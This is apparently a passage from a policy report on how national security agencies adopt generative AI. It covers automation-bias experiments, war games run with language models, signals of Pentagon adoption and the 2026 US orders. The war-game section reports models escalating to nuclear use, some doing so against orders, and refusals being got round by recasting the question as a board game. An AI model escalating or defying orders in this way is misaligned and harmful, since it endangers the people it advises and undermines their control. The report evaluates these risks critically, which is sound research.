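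Political encouragement and fear of attack probably also lead to different depths of use. A mayor can respond to political encouragement by announcing a deployment, even if staff hardly use the tool. An announcement does less for cyber defenders, because flaws remain until someone finds and repairs them. Use in Chinese offices would therefore be widespread but often shallow, while a smaller group of cyber specialists would use the tools intensively. Usage logs from both groups would test this prediction, though Chinese officials have a reason to publicise their deployments and the NSA has strong reasons to hide its own.

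## Experiments on AI and human judgement in military decisions

Few of the Chinese hospitals that installed DeepSeek published test results, and armed forces publish even less about the tools their planners use. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose software for drafting military plans and note that public evaluations of such systems remain limited. Researchers have partly filled this gap with experiments, either recording whether people follow a machine's advice or asking a language model what a government should do in a crisis.

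Both are relevant to systems such as Maven, in which models suggest targets and people decide what to do. Those people are a good safeguard only if they notice when a suggestion is wrong.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice more readily than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) connects automation bias with two accidents in 2003, in which errors by Patriot missile systems and crews' habit of relying on automatic settings contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's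 combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with partly hidden aircraft and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it was correct, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

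When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These rates measure reliance on AI rather than automation bias, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The fall at the top also depends on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that a training course would change how much anyone relies on AI. But its findings are a reason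 to test staff after a short course instead of assuming that a little training is safer than none.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

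Those percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice, because the totals include trials with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may their greater skill at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

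Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This finding is doubtful. They say the analysis covers only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% = 519). If the total includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, a cadet who answered correctly at first and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

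Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Responding to such labels makes officers safer if the labels are true, but less safe if an office calls a tool "tested" because it has passed a security review.

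The experiment is also more like target identification than work with a chatbot. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a picture, but an officer reading a one-page brief may have no quick way to find out what it omits.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes some of the best-known early war games. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

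*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among players or just to state the team's actions. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are not evidence about current tools.

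In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 nuclear-crisis games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced.

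At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but it escalated much further in the eight that had a deadline and won six of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

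Three moves in the tournament ended as all-out nuclear strikes, but only Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these two strikes as GPT-5.2's own choices, so the results are easy to misquote.

The rules also encouraged escalation. Whichever side escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that never concedes under these rules may be playing the game well. Payne did not test human experts under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show whether the models are unusually aggressive.

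### How much the question matters

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a single decision, the last move of a fictional conflict. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. In one version, the country is already certain to win, so a strike gains nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt, but never with a Japanese one. The launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent added an instruction that contained nothing about strategy and only required all analysis to be written in English.

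Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about nuclear use, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. An office that tests only the direct question could be reassured by a refusal and miss what the model recommends when someone words the request differently.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) checked more systematically whether a model's answers are stable. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half on crises and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and adding sentences produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

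In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. The share that recommended either threatening or using them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of crisis prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, 31% of recommendations were nuclear when a model was advising North Korea, compared with 10% when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may partly reflect countries' real doctrines.

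GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One move in a board game against an opponent that cannot retaliate, with an English prompt | Launched in 100% of runs |
| Payne | A long crisis between two nuclear powers | Used tactical weapons in 64% of games; never chose all-out war |
| Jensen and colleagues | A multiple-choice question about what a real country should do | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

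The percentages count different things, and a long game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even so, nobody could predict GPT-5.2's behaviour in one row from its behaviour in another. When a headline reports that a model "chooses nuclear war" in a given share of cases, that share depends at least as much on the test as on the model.

### From a game to a headquarters

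Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as committed in some form to human control. More realistically, a model would draft options or a brief for people to discuss. Staff can ask for more information, consult allies or reject every option, but most of these experiments allow none of that. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. A system with its own instructions, documents and tools may also behave differently from the models tested.

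Assessing a crisis is also a different task from winning a game. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), researchers asked models about the risk that the war involving Iran would become a global one. Their answers included dangers such as a stray missile hitting a major power's territory, but did not default to apocalyptic predictions. There was no correct answer to check them against, so the answers are evidence of a measured tone but not of accuracy.

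The results also go out of date quickly as new models are released. The three studies tested three versions of Claude Sonnet (4, 4.5 and 4.6), but none covered the GPT-6 models that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing by the end of the year. Planners can't assume that a newer version will be either more or less restrained.

The studies are still useful for deciding what to test first, because some findings recur across models and methods. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that models escalated, as did Xu and colleagues (2025) in 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. How often models escalate varies enormously, however. A more consistent finding, reported by Lamparth and colleagues, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues, is that a model's advice depends on details of the question that should matter little to a commander.

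An office should therefore test a model on work like its own before using it to recommend responses to an adversary, rank targets or judge an opponent's intentions. The case for delay is strongest where a superior sees only one answer and has no time to check it. These experiments give much less reason to delay using models for translation or routine drafting, although those tasks need accuracy checks too.

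### Testing within 30 days

None of this research appeared quickly enough to inform a deployment that met Hegseth's 30-day target. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Payne's paper followed about two months later, and the other two took eight months. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the cadets in May 2025 and posted their results eleven months later.

Most of that time goes into designing a study, recruiting people and writing up the results. Repeating a finished test on a new model is much faster. Touchent's main experiment takes 360 short requests per model, and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues takes 47,570. If computer access is arranged beforehand, either should fit easily within 30 days.

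An office could write similar scenarios from its own closed cases. Its experts would agree in advance on which recommendations are unacceptable, since many cases have no single right answer. For each new model, testers would run every scenario several times, reorder the options, change the wording, and add or remove a deadline. They should test the complete system that staff will use. They should keep the scenarios private, because developers may train later models on published ones.

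Testing the people takes longer but can also start early. An office could recruit a standing panel of analysts and prepare briefs with known errors. The analysts would record their own judgement before seeing the model's advice, and testers would count only the cases where the two differ. This would avoid the problem in the cadet study's figures. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the aircraft test, so a panel could probably complete a somewhat longer exercise within a fortnight.

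The panel should repeat the exercise even when a new model makes fewer mistakes. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A better model could therefore make its users less likely to catch its remaining errors.

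## Signals that rapid adoption has begun, and forecasts of it

An office that has test scenarios and a panel of analysts ready still needs to know when to use them. Published user totals come too late, because staff already have the tool by then. Contracts, security approvals and other early signs give more warning but are less reliable, since agencies buy and approve many tools that few people ever use.

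### Eight signals, from early to late

This order assumes that leaders introduce a commercial model from the top.

| Signal | Where to look | What can fake it | Level of use it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy deadlines and waivers | Memos, speeches, law firms' summaries | Deadlines that nobody enforces | None yet, only intent |
| Standing contracts open to many offices | Procurement records, company announcements | High ceilings with no orders | None yet, but access becomes possible |
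| Security authorisations | FedRAMP and DISA listings, suppliers' announcements | Approval of a service that no office goes on to use | Permission for access |
| Purchases of secure computing | Budget requests, hardware orders | Requests that Congress cuts; machines meant for other work | Room for heavier or classified use |
| User accounts and query volume | Officials' statements, platform logs | Automatic accounts, one-time visitors, prompts sent by software | Access, or regular use if the figures cover active people per week |
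| Connection to live data and tools | Approvals for specific connections, system logs | Demonstrations; staff uploading files by hand | Integration |
| Authority for agents to act | Written delegations, permission settings, logs of completed actions | Saved chatbots that officials call agents | Authority to act |
| Removal of the manual procedure | Revised manuals, abolished forms and posts | One piece of software replacing another; budget cuts | Integration, or authority to act if nobody reviews the result |

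Outsiders can usually follow the first four signals and part of the fifth. The others depend mostly on internal records.

The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 is best known for its 30-day target for new models, but a provision on funding may matter more for integration. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, officials are to review the funding of military exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI, so a commander who ignores the order could lose funding. The memo also names seven leading projects, including Agent Network, which develops agents for battle management "from campaign planning through execution". This shows where leaders want to use agents, but not whether any agent has permission to act.

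Spending on secure computing is most useful as a sign of classified use, because an agency can give everyone an unclassified chatbot on a commercial cloud without buying secure computing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June 2026 that secret work needs a cloud that is cut off from other systems and that only the department can use. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that the department was asking for close to $30 billion in fiscal year 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them.

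Prompt counts are a good check on user totals. By 22 May 2026 GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user, or roughly two a week for someone who joined at the start. Three weeks later Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, which is hard to believe given the prompt count. About 1.1 million people had tried the platform by 2 February, and one prompt from each of them every working day after that would have added up to more than 80 million by late May.

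Agent counts need similar care. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said on 23 April that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users at the time, so at most one user in twelve had built one. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) also quotes Glassman as saying that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the platform. Staff under that pressure may build an agent because their managers want to see one.

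The retirement of an old tool can also be mistaken for deeper use of AI. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2026) announced that the functions of GAMECHANGER, a search tool for policy documents, would move into GenAI.mil on 26 June. That change replaced one piece of software with another and didn't eliminate any manual procedure. Falling demand for human help would be stronger evidence of deeper use. In less than three months, the Army built Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about policy. An Army specialist quoted by MeriTalk said that it reduces the demands on senior recruiters and can reduce unnecessary help-desk tickets. Ticket numbers from before and after its introduction would be harder to inflate than a count of accounts.

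The intervals between signals may shrink. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is piloting AI agents that do part of the paperwork for authorities to operate. If the agents shorten the reviews, planners who rely on older approval times will expect more warning than they get.

### Which signals came first at the Pentagon

The Pentagon is a convenient test of this order because its officials have published so many dates. The rise in users began on 9 December 2025, when a memo from Hegseth made GenAI.mil available immediately to the whole department (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported the total of 1.1 million users 55 days later.

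| Signal | Date | Distance from the opening |
|---|---|---|
| IL5 authorisation for OpenAI's models through Azure | By 3 September 2024 | 15 months before |
| Contracts with four AI companies | June and July 2025 | 5 to 6 months before |
| White House AI Action Plan | July 2025 | 4 to 5 months before |
| IL5 authorisation for Google's service | In place at the opening | Unknown |
| Memo opening the platform to all staff | 9 December 2025 | Same day |
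| Strategy memo with deadlines and waivers | 9 January 2026 | 1 month after |
| Report of 100,000 agents | 23 April 2026 | 4½ months after |
| Request for close to $30 billion for computing | Public by 12 June 2026 | 6 months after |
| Older search tool moved into GenAI.mil | 26 June 2026 | 6½ months after |

Two signals gave planners four to five months of useful warning. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each won a contract worth up to $200 million, and the White House published its AI Action Plan, which the War Department later cited when it announced the platform. Planners would still have struggled to know what to prepare for, since Vincent (2025) reported on the day of the launch that details of the implementation were sparse. On the same day, Google Cloud (2025) described its service as authorised at IL5, but did not say when it was approved.

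The deadlines and waivers arrived a month after staff had access, although they should come first. They could still be early signs of integration, because the memo's rules on data and exercises concern how units work. The computing request also came too late to predict chatbot accounts, but it may be an early sign of classified use. Harper reported that in September James Mazol still described frontier models on secret networks as a plan. Planners should therefore judge a signal separately for each level of use and each network.

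The size of the jump depends on when the department had its 80,000 earlier users. Mazol dated that figure to January 2025. In May 2026, Smith (2026) gave it as the total from "a year ago" in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, and in June Michael dated it to December 2025. At an event covered in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, also dated it to just before the rollout. If Michael and Stanley are right, the number of users rose almost fourteenfold in 55 days. If only Mazol is right, use of the older chatbots may have grown during 2025, which would make the jump smaller. Planners who want to detect a severalfold rise should record the number of users before it begins.

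Growth then nearly stopped, with the total rising by about 100,000 in the 80 days to 23 April, before it reached 1.7 million by the end of June. The second rise followed the release of agents on the platform, but pressure from leaders could also explain it.

The table omits the sign that Michael thought important, pent-up demand. He said staff already used AI in their private lives and knew what it could do, but it "just wasn't available at work". Attempts to visit blocked chatbots could have revealed this demand before December. Sign-ups for training also show demand, but later. By June, 50,000 people had signed up to learn about the technology and there was still a waiting list, although 1.5 million had already used it.

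### False alarms

The authorisation of OpenAI's models at IL5 was the longest false alarm, since no shared platform or general order followed for 15 months. If the figure of 80,000 is right for December 2025, generative AI had reached less than 3% of the workforce by then.

Announcements of new models also included forecasts of adoption. When the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow Gemini. On 9 February 2026 the department said OpenAI's models would be "readily available to all Department personnel", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Staff got ChatGPT 203 days later and never got Claude.

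Trade news can also report a plan as if it had already happened. The same MeriTalk article described Grok as the second model to join the platform. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, from about the same time, noted that reports had not yet confirmed this, and Vincent dates Grok's arrival to 31 August. In July Edwards wrote that GenAI.mil already hosted tools from OpenAI, SpaceX and other companies at impact levels 6 and 7. Edwards probably confused the platform with the separate agreements on classified networks, since Stanley still described higher classification levels as a future step.

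The number of users did not visibly change even when ChatGPT and Grok actually arrived. It was 1.7 million at the end of June and, if Mazol's September figure was current, still 1.7 million three weeks after the two models arrived. People who already had Gemini could switch models or use several without adding to the total.

One large rise and a handful of false alarms are too few cases to estimate how reliable any signal is. A researcher would need a list of offices that received similar contracts or approvals, including the many where little happened afterwards.

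### Adoption without early signals

Sometimes AI arrives inside a product that staff already use. Brandon Dixon, of the security company Ent, described human resources employees at a hospitality company who uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta AI. An employer watching only for new AI contracts or accounts would have missed this. Government suppliers also add AI to ordinary office software, so a planner needs to watch for software updates as well as purchases.

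The order of signals in the table does not reliably apply to open-weight models or secret exceptions. Chinese local governments could use DeepSeek's models without a contract with the company because the weights were free. The NSA reportedly adopted Mythos Preview while its parent department was officially removing Anthropic's products, so anyone relying on public policy would have expected the opposite.

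### Combining several signals

Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing many imperfect signals rather than relying on one. A planner can do this with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, but only with a starting probability and some idea of how often each signal is wrong. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 offices will have a diffusion event in the next six months. Before any signals appear, a given office has a 10% chance of an event, or odds of 1 to 9. A new contract appears in 80% of the offices that will have an event and 20% of the others, so it is four times as common in the first group. A jump in blocked visits to chatbots appears in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it is three times as common.

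If the two signals are independent, the planner can multiply 1 × 4 × 3 to get 12, which gives odds of 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%. Independence here means that, within each group, offices with a new contract are no more likely than the rest to have a jump in blocked visits.

The start of a security review could take the place of the blocked visits in this example, but a review often follows from signing a contract. If, among offices with a contract, a review starts in 75% of those with an event coming and 50% of the others, it is only 1.5 times as likely when an event is coming. Seeing a review start would then raise the probability of an event from 31% to 40%, or odds of 6 to 9. If every contract led automatically to a review, the probability would stay at 31%.

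| What the planner has seen | Offices with an event coming | Other offices | Probability of an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| New contract | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Contract and independent jump in blocked visits | 48 | 36 | 57% |
| Contract and related security review | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Contract, but no jump in blocked visits | 32 | 144 | 18% |

A missing signal is also evidence. If the planner checks for blocked visits and finds no jump, the probability falls from 31% to 18%. Someone who records only the signals that appear will overestimate the chance of an event.

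In the Pentagon's case, the AI Action Plan, the contracts and the launch all came from one administration pursuing one goal, so a planner who treated them as three independent signals would have been much too confident. Contracts and blocked visits are a better pair because they are more independent: contracts depend on leaders and blocked visits depend on staff, though news of a contract may make staff curious.

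The starting probability matters as much as the signals. If diffusion events happened in only 1% of offices, the same two independent signals would raise the probability to 11%. Planners cannot estimate this rate from historical cases of rapid adoption, because people remember those cases for being unusual.

### What forecasters have said about adoption

Forecasters could supply a better starting probability, but most of the methods that Sarma and colleagues review predict what AI will be able to do, not how widely people will use it. Even some forecasts that seem to concern adoption are about capability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116. The survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions, although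 Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. The 69-year gap therefore reflects how people react to different wording more than how long adoption takes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose first results Murphy and colleagues published in 2025, forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist. Hours are a better measure of regular use than accounts. The median expert expected 18% in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. However, the forecast covers the whole economy, and nobody can check its accuracy until 2030.

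Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has a strong record on well-specified, short-term questions, according to Sarma and colleagues. They report that between 2020 and early 2026, its users moved their forecast for the arrival of AGI from about 2070 to about 2033. That forecast concerns capability rather than adoption, and its accuracy is still unknown.

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the Pentagon begins contracting directly with the leading AI company in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy slows integration. The real contracts came more than a year earlier. The scenario's slow integration fits GenAI.mil, which still had no link to e-mail in September, but fits Maven poorly.

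Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. The leaders often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with a jaw wired shut. None of the interviewees was confident of predicting the future, and the paper avoids timelines.

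The survey and market forecasts in Sarma and colleagues' chapter on methods do not cover classified networks, policing or authority to act. Economy-wide forecasts are a weak substitute, because a single order can give a whole department access to a tool while use elsewhere grows gradually.

The most specific forecasts of military use have been promises from officials and suppliers, and the tools have arrived later than promised. In mid-June, OpenAI planned to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in July, but it arrived on August 31. Vaintrob, who expected slow government adoption overall, underestimated how quickly staff would try the tools. Within ten months, more than a million people had tried a single platform, though she may still be right about deeper use.

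Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change what they predict. An official's promised date can do this because the department will put people to work on meeting it. Planners can still use such dates, but should add several months if the supplier is new to the platform.

Better forecasts would also need reliable data on outcomes. Suppose forecasters had been asked whether a million people would use GenAI.mil every day by July 2026. The answer would have been yes according to Michael's statement in June, but almost certainly no according to Mazol's in September, which put the number of near-daily users at about half a million. A question about how many different people send a prompt in a given week would be easier to settle, if the department published its counting method.

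### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can read contracts and budget requests, but they cannot see how analysts use a model on a secret network. The Pentagon was "broadly unforthcoming" even about GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, when DefenseScoop repeatedly asked about real uses.

Public statements about classified work are hard to check against each other. In June, Michael said that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI can help decide when to strike. The BBC's sources said Maven's language models helped to identify potential targets. Both accounts could be true if people make the final list from a longer set of AI suggestions, or if practice differed between commands. Michael also said that every combatant command now has access to AI, but access alone does not show how any of them uses it.

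Silence is therefore weak evidence that classified use is rare. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that some agency has given agents authority to act. If the public would hear nothing in 90% of cases where an agency had done this, and in 99% of cases where none had, silence lowers the estimate only to about 9%.

Much of what the public knows about Claude's use on secret networks was revealed because the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute that went to court. Suppliers on good terms with their customers have no such reason to reveal anything, so public knowledge of classified use probably overrepresents cases that ended in a dispute.

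Insiders see more, but often only within their own agency. Mazol said frontier models would also go into special access programmes, whose details the government restricts even among people with top secret clearances. An official with complete logs from the department's main secret network could miss a rapid rise in AI use in such a programme. Senior officials can compare the Pentagon's seven leading projects through monthly reports, but these cover projects that leaders had already chosen to promote.

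Agencies could tell one another how many people use a model each week and how many actions software completes without approval, while keeping the work itself secret. Those numbers could still be sensitive, because an adversary might infer from a sudden jump in one programme that an operation was under way. Reporting broad ranges some weeks late would reduce that danger, but it would also give agencies less warning of rapid adoption.

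## What the US orders of 2026 require agencies to prepare

An agency that spots an early signal of rapid adoption needs to have a response ready. In June 2026 President Trump signed two orders that set out some of what American agencies must prepare. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, deals with advance access to powerful new models and with cyber defence. NSPM-11, of 5 June, applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and covers subjects from buying models to training staff. Trump wanted both orders to speed up adoption, so neither is a contingency plan for a sudden rush, but planners can still assess what each would leave in place if a rush came.

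### What NSPM-11 would make ready

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. The purpose is to close the gap between the tools available to the public and those available to national security staff. Hegseth's January memo gave officials 30 days from a model's public release to bring it in, but NSPM-11 sets no maximum delay, so an agency could revise its procedures on time and still take nine months to admit a new supplier. The more certain benefit is having a second or third supplier when one fails or leaves, which the Pentagon badly lacked when it had to remove Claude.

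The White House science adviser and the director of OMB had 90 days to write a roadmap for secure computing. It should include facilities for highly classified work and an AI test range, presumably a protected place to try systems on realistic national security tasks. Both depend on funding from Congress. Planners can use the roadmap to see what capacity to expect and when, but an agency that faces a rush next spring will have to manage with the computers it already has.

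The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies, also had to submit standard methods for testing AI. They and the NSA had to write a strategy setting baseline security practices. Common testing methods could do for accuracy and reliability what FedRAMP does for security, although each office would still have to test the model on its own work.

NSPM-11 also creates a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies can call on, the closest match to the standby teams that Vaintrob recommended. Crowell & Moring lawyers pointed out in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that nobody has explained how the reserve will be set up, and asked whether companies that want government work will feel obliged to lend it their staff. In a rush, the reserve's usefulness would depend heavily on security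 clearances, because an expert who has to wait months for one can't help with urgent work on a classified system.

The Pentagon and the DNI had to write a curriculum for existing staff and put it into use within 120 days. It should teach people to use AI within the rules and keep them up to date on what models can and can't do. Training is one of the cheaper things to prepare, but the Pentagon still had a waiting list for it in June.

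### The rule against switching a system off

Under the provision most plainly linked to the Anthropic dispute, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or to disable or degrade it. No one may materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording does not make clear whether a company could switch a system off if the government agreed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum applies the requirement for prior approval to disabling and degrading as well as modifying.

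A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model, but the company will still be able to do so while the model runs on the company's machines. An agency that wants to remove that ability needs a copy of the model on machines that it or a trusted host controls. It also needs someone who can approve changes quickly, because if a developer finds a serious security flaw, slow approval would leave the flawed version running.

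As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The requirement extends to subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's lawyers interpret it as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text doesn't mention such limits, although a contractual ban on some uses could count as a way to prevent use.

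The head of an agency may grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for testing or mission-critical work, but must report each one in writing to two senior White House officials within 30 days. An exception like the NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview would at least leave a record inside government. Planners should also expect that a termination order could come at short notice. The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude, so an office that relies on one supplier needs to know in advance which tasks it would move first and which it would do by hand.

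The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for malfunctions, attacks and data leaks, and recovering from them, but no provision in the public text uses the term or orders anyone to prepare such a response. The classified annex or the later policies may require one. Until they do, an office can meet every published deadline without having a plan for responding to a leak from its AI system.

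### Eleven deadlines

| Due | Task | Responsible | What the deadline requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary | An updated directive |
| 3 September | Governance of AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, OMB | A policy with reporting requirements |
| 3 September | Classified annex | Not named | A secret document |
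| 3 September | Secure computing and test range | White House science adviser, OMB | A roadmap |
| 3 October 2026 | Procurement | Pentagon, intelligence agencies | Revised procedures |
| 3 October | Protection of American AI from theft and copying | Pentagon, Energy Department, DNI, NSA | Partnerships with willing companies |
| 3 October | Shared data and models | Pentagon, Energy Department, DNI, NSA | The start of joint exchanges |
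| 3 October | Reserve of outside experts | Office of Personnel Management | The start of efforts to establish it |
| 3 October | Training | Pentagon, DNI | A curriculum in use |
| 3 October | Risk management and security practices | Pentagon, DNI, NSA | A strategy for White House review |
| 3 October | Testing methods | Pentagon, DNI | Methods for White House review |

The update to Directive 3000.09 is the easiest of these for outsiders to check, because the Pentagon has published earlier versions. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it.

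For most of the other tasks, the lack of a public document would be weak evidence that an agency missed its deadline. The annex is meant to be secret. Agencies can meet the deadlines for the testing methods and the risk strategy by sending documents to the White House, which has no deadline for its review, and the testing methods need only be published "where appropriate". Personnel officials could meet theirs by holding a meeting about the reserve. A planner inside government should therefore ask the responsible office what exists, and treat compliance as unconfirmed until someone can produce the document.

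Congress may also find it harder to check federal contractors' work for the executive branch. On 20 November, Trump ordered contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about that work. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, they must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers privileged. Those could include messages between a model's developer and the agency testing the model.

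### Directive 3000.09 and authority to act

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before that revision, explained that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", although people often assume that a human must approve every strike. An office that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires this review before development and again before fielding.

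The design standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). This is the closest the Pentagon has to a formal check before giving AI authority to act in combat. But outsiders can't tell how often it is applied. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials do not discuss which weapons have been reviewed.

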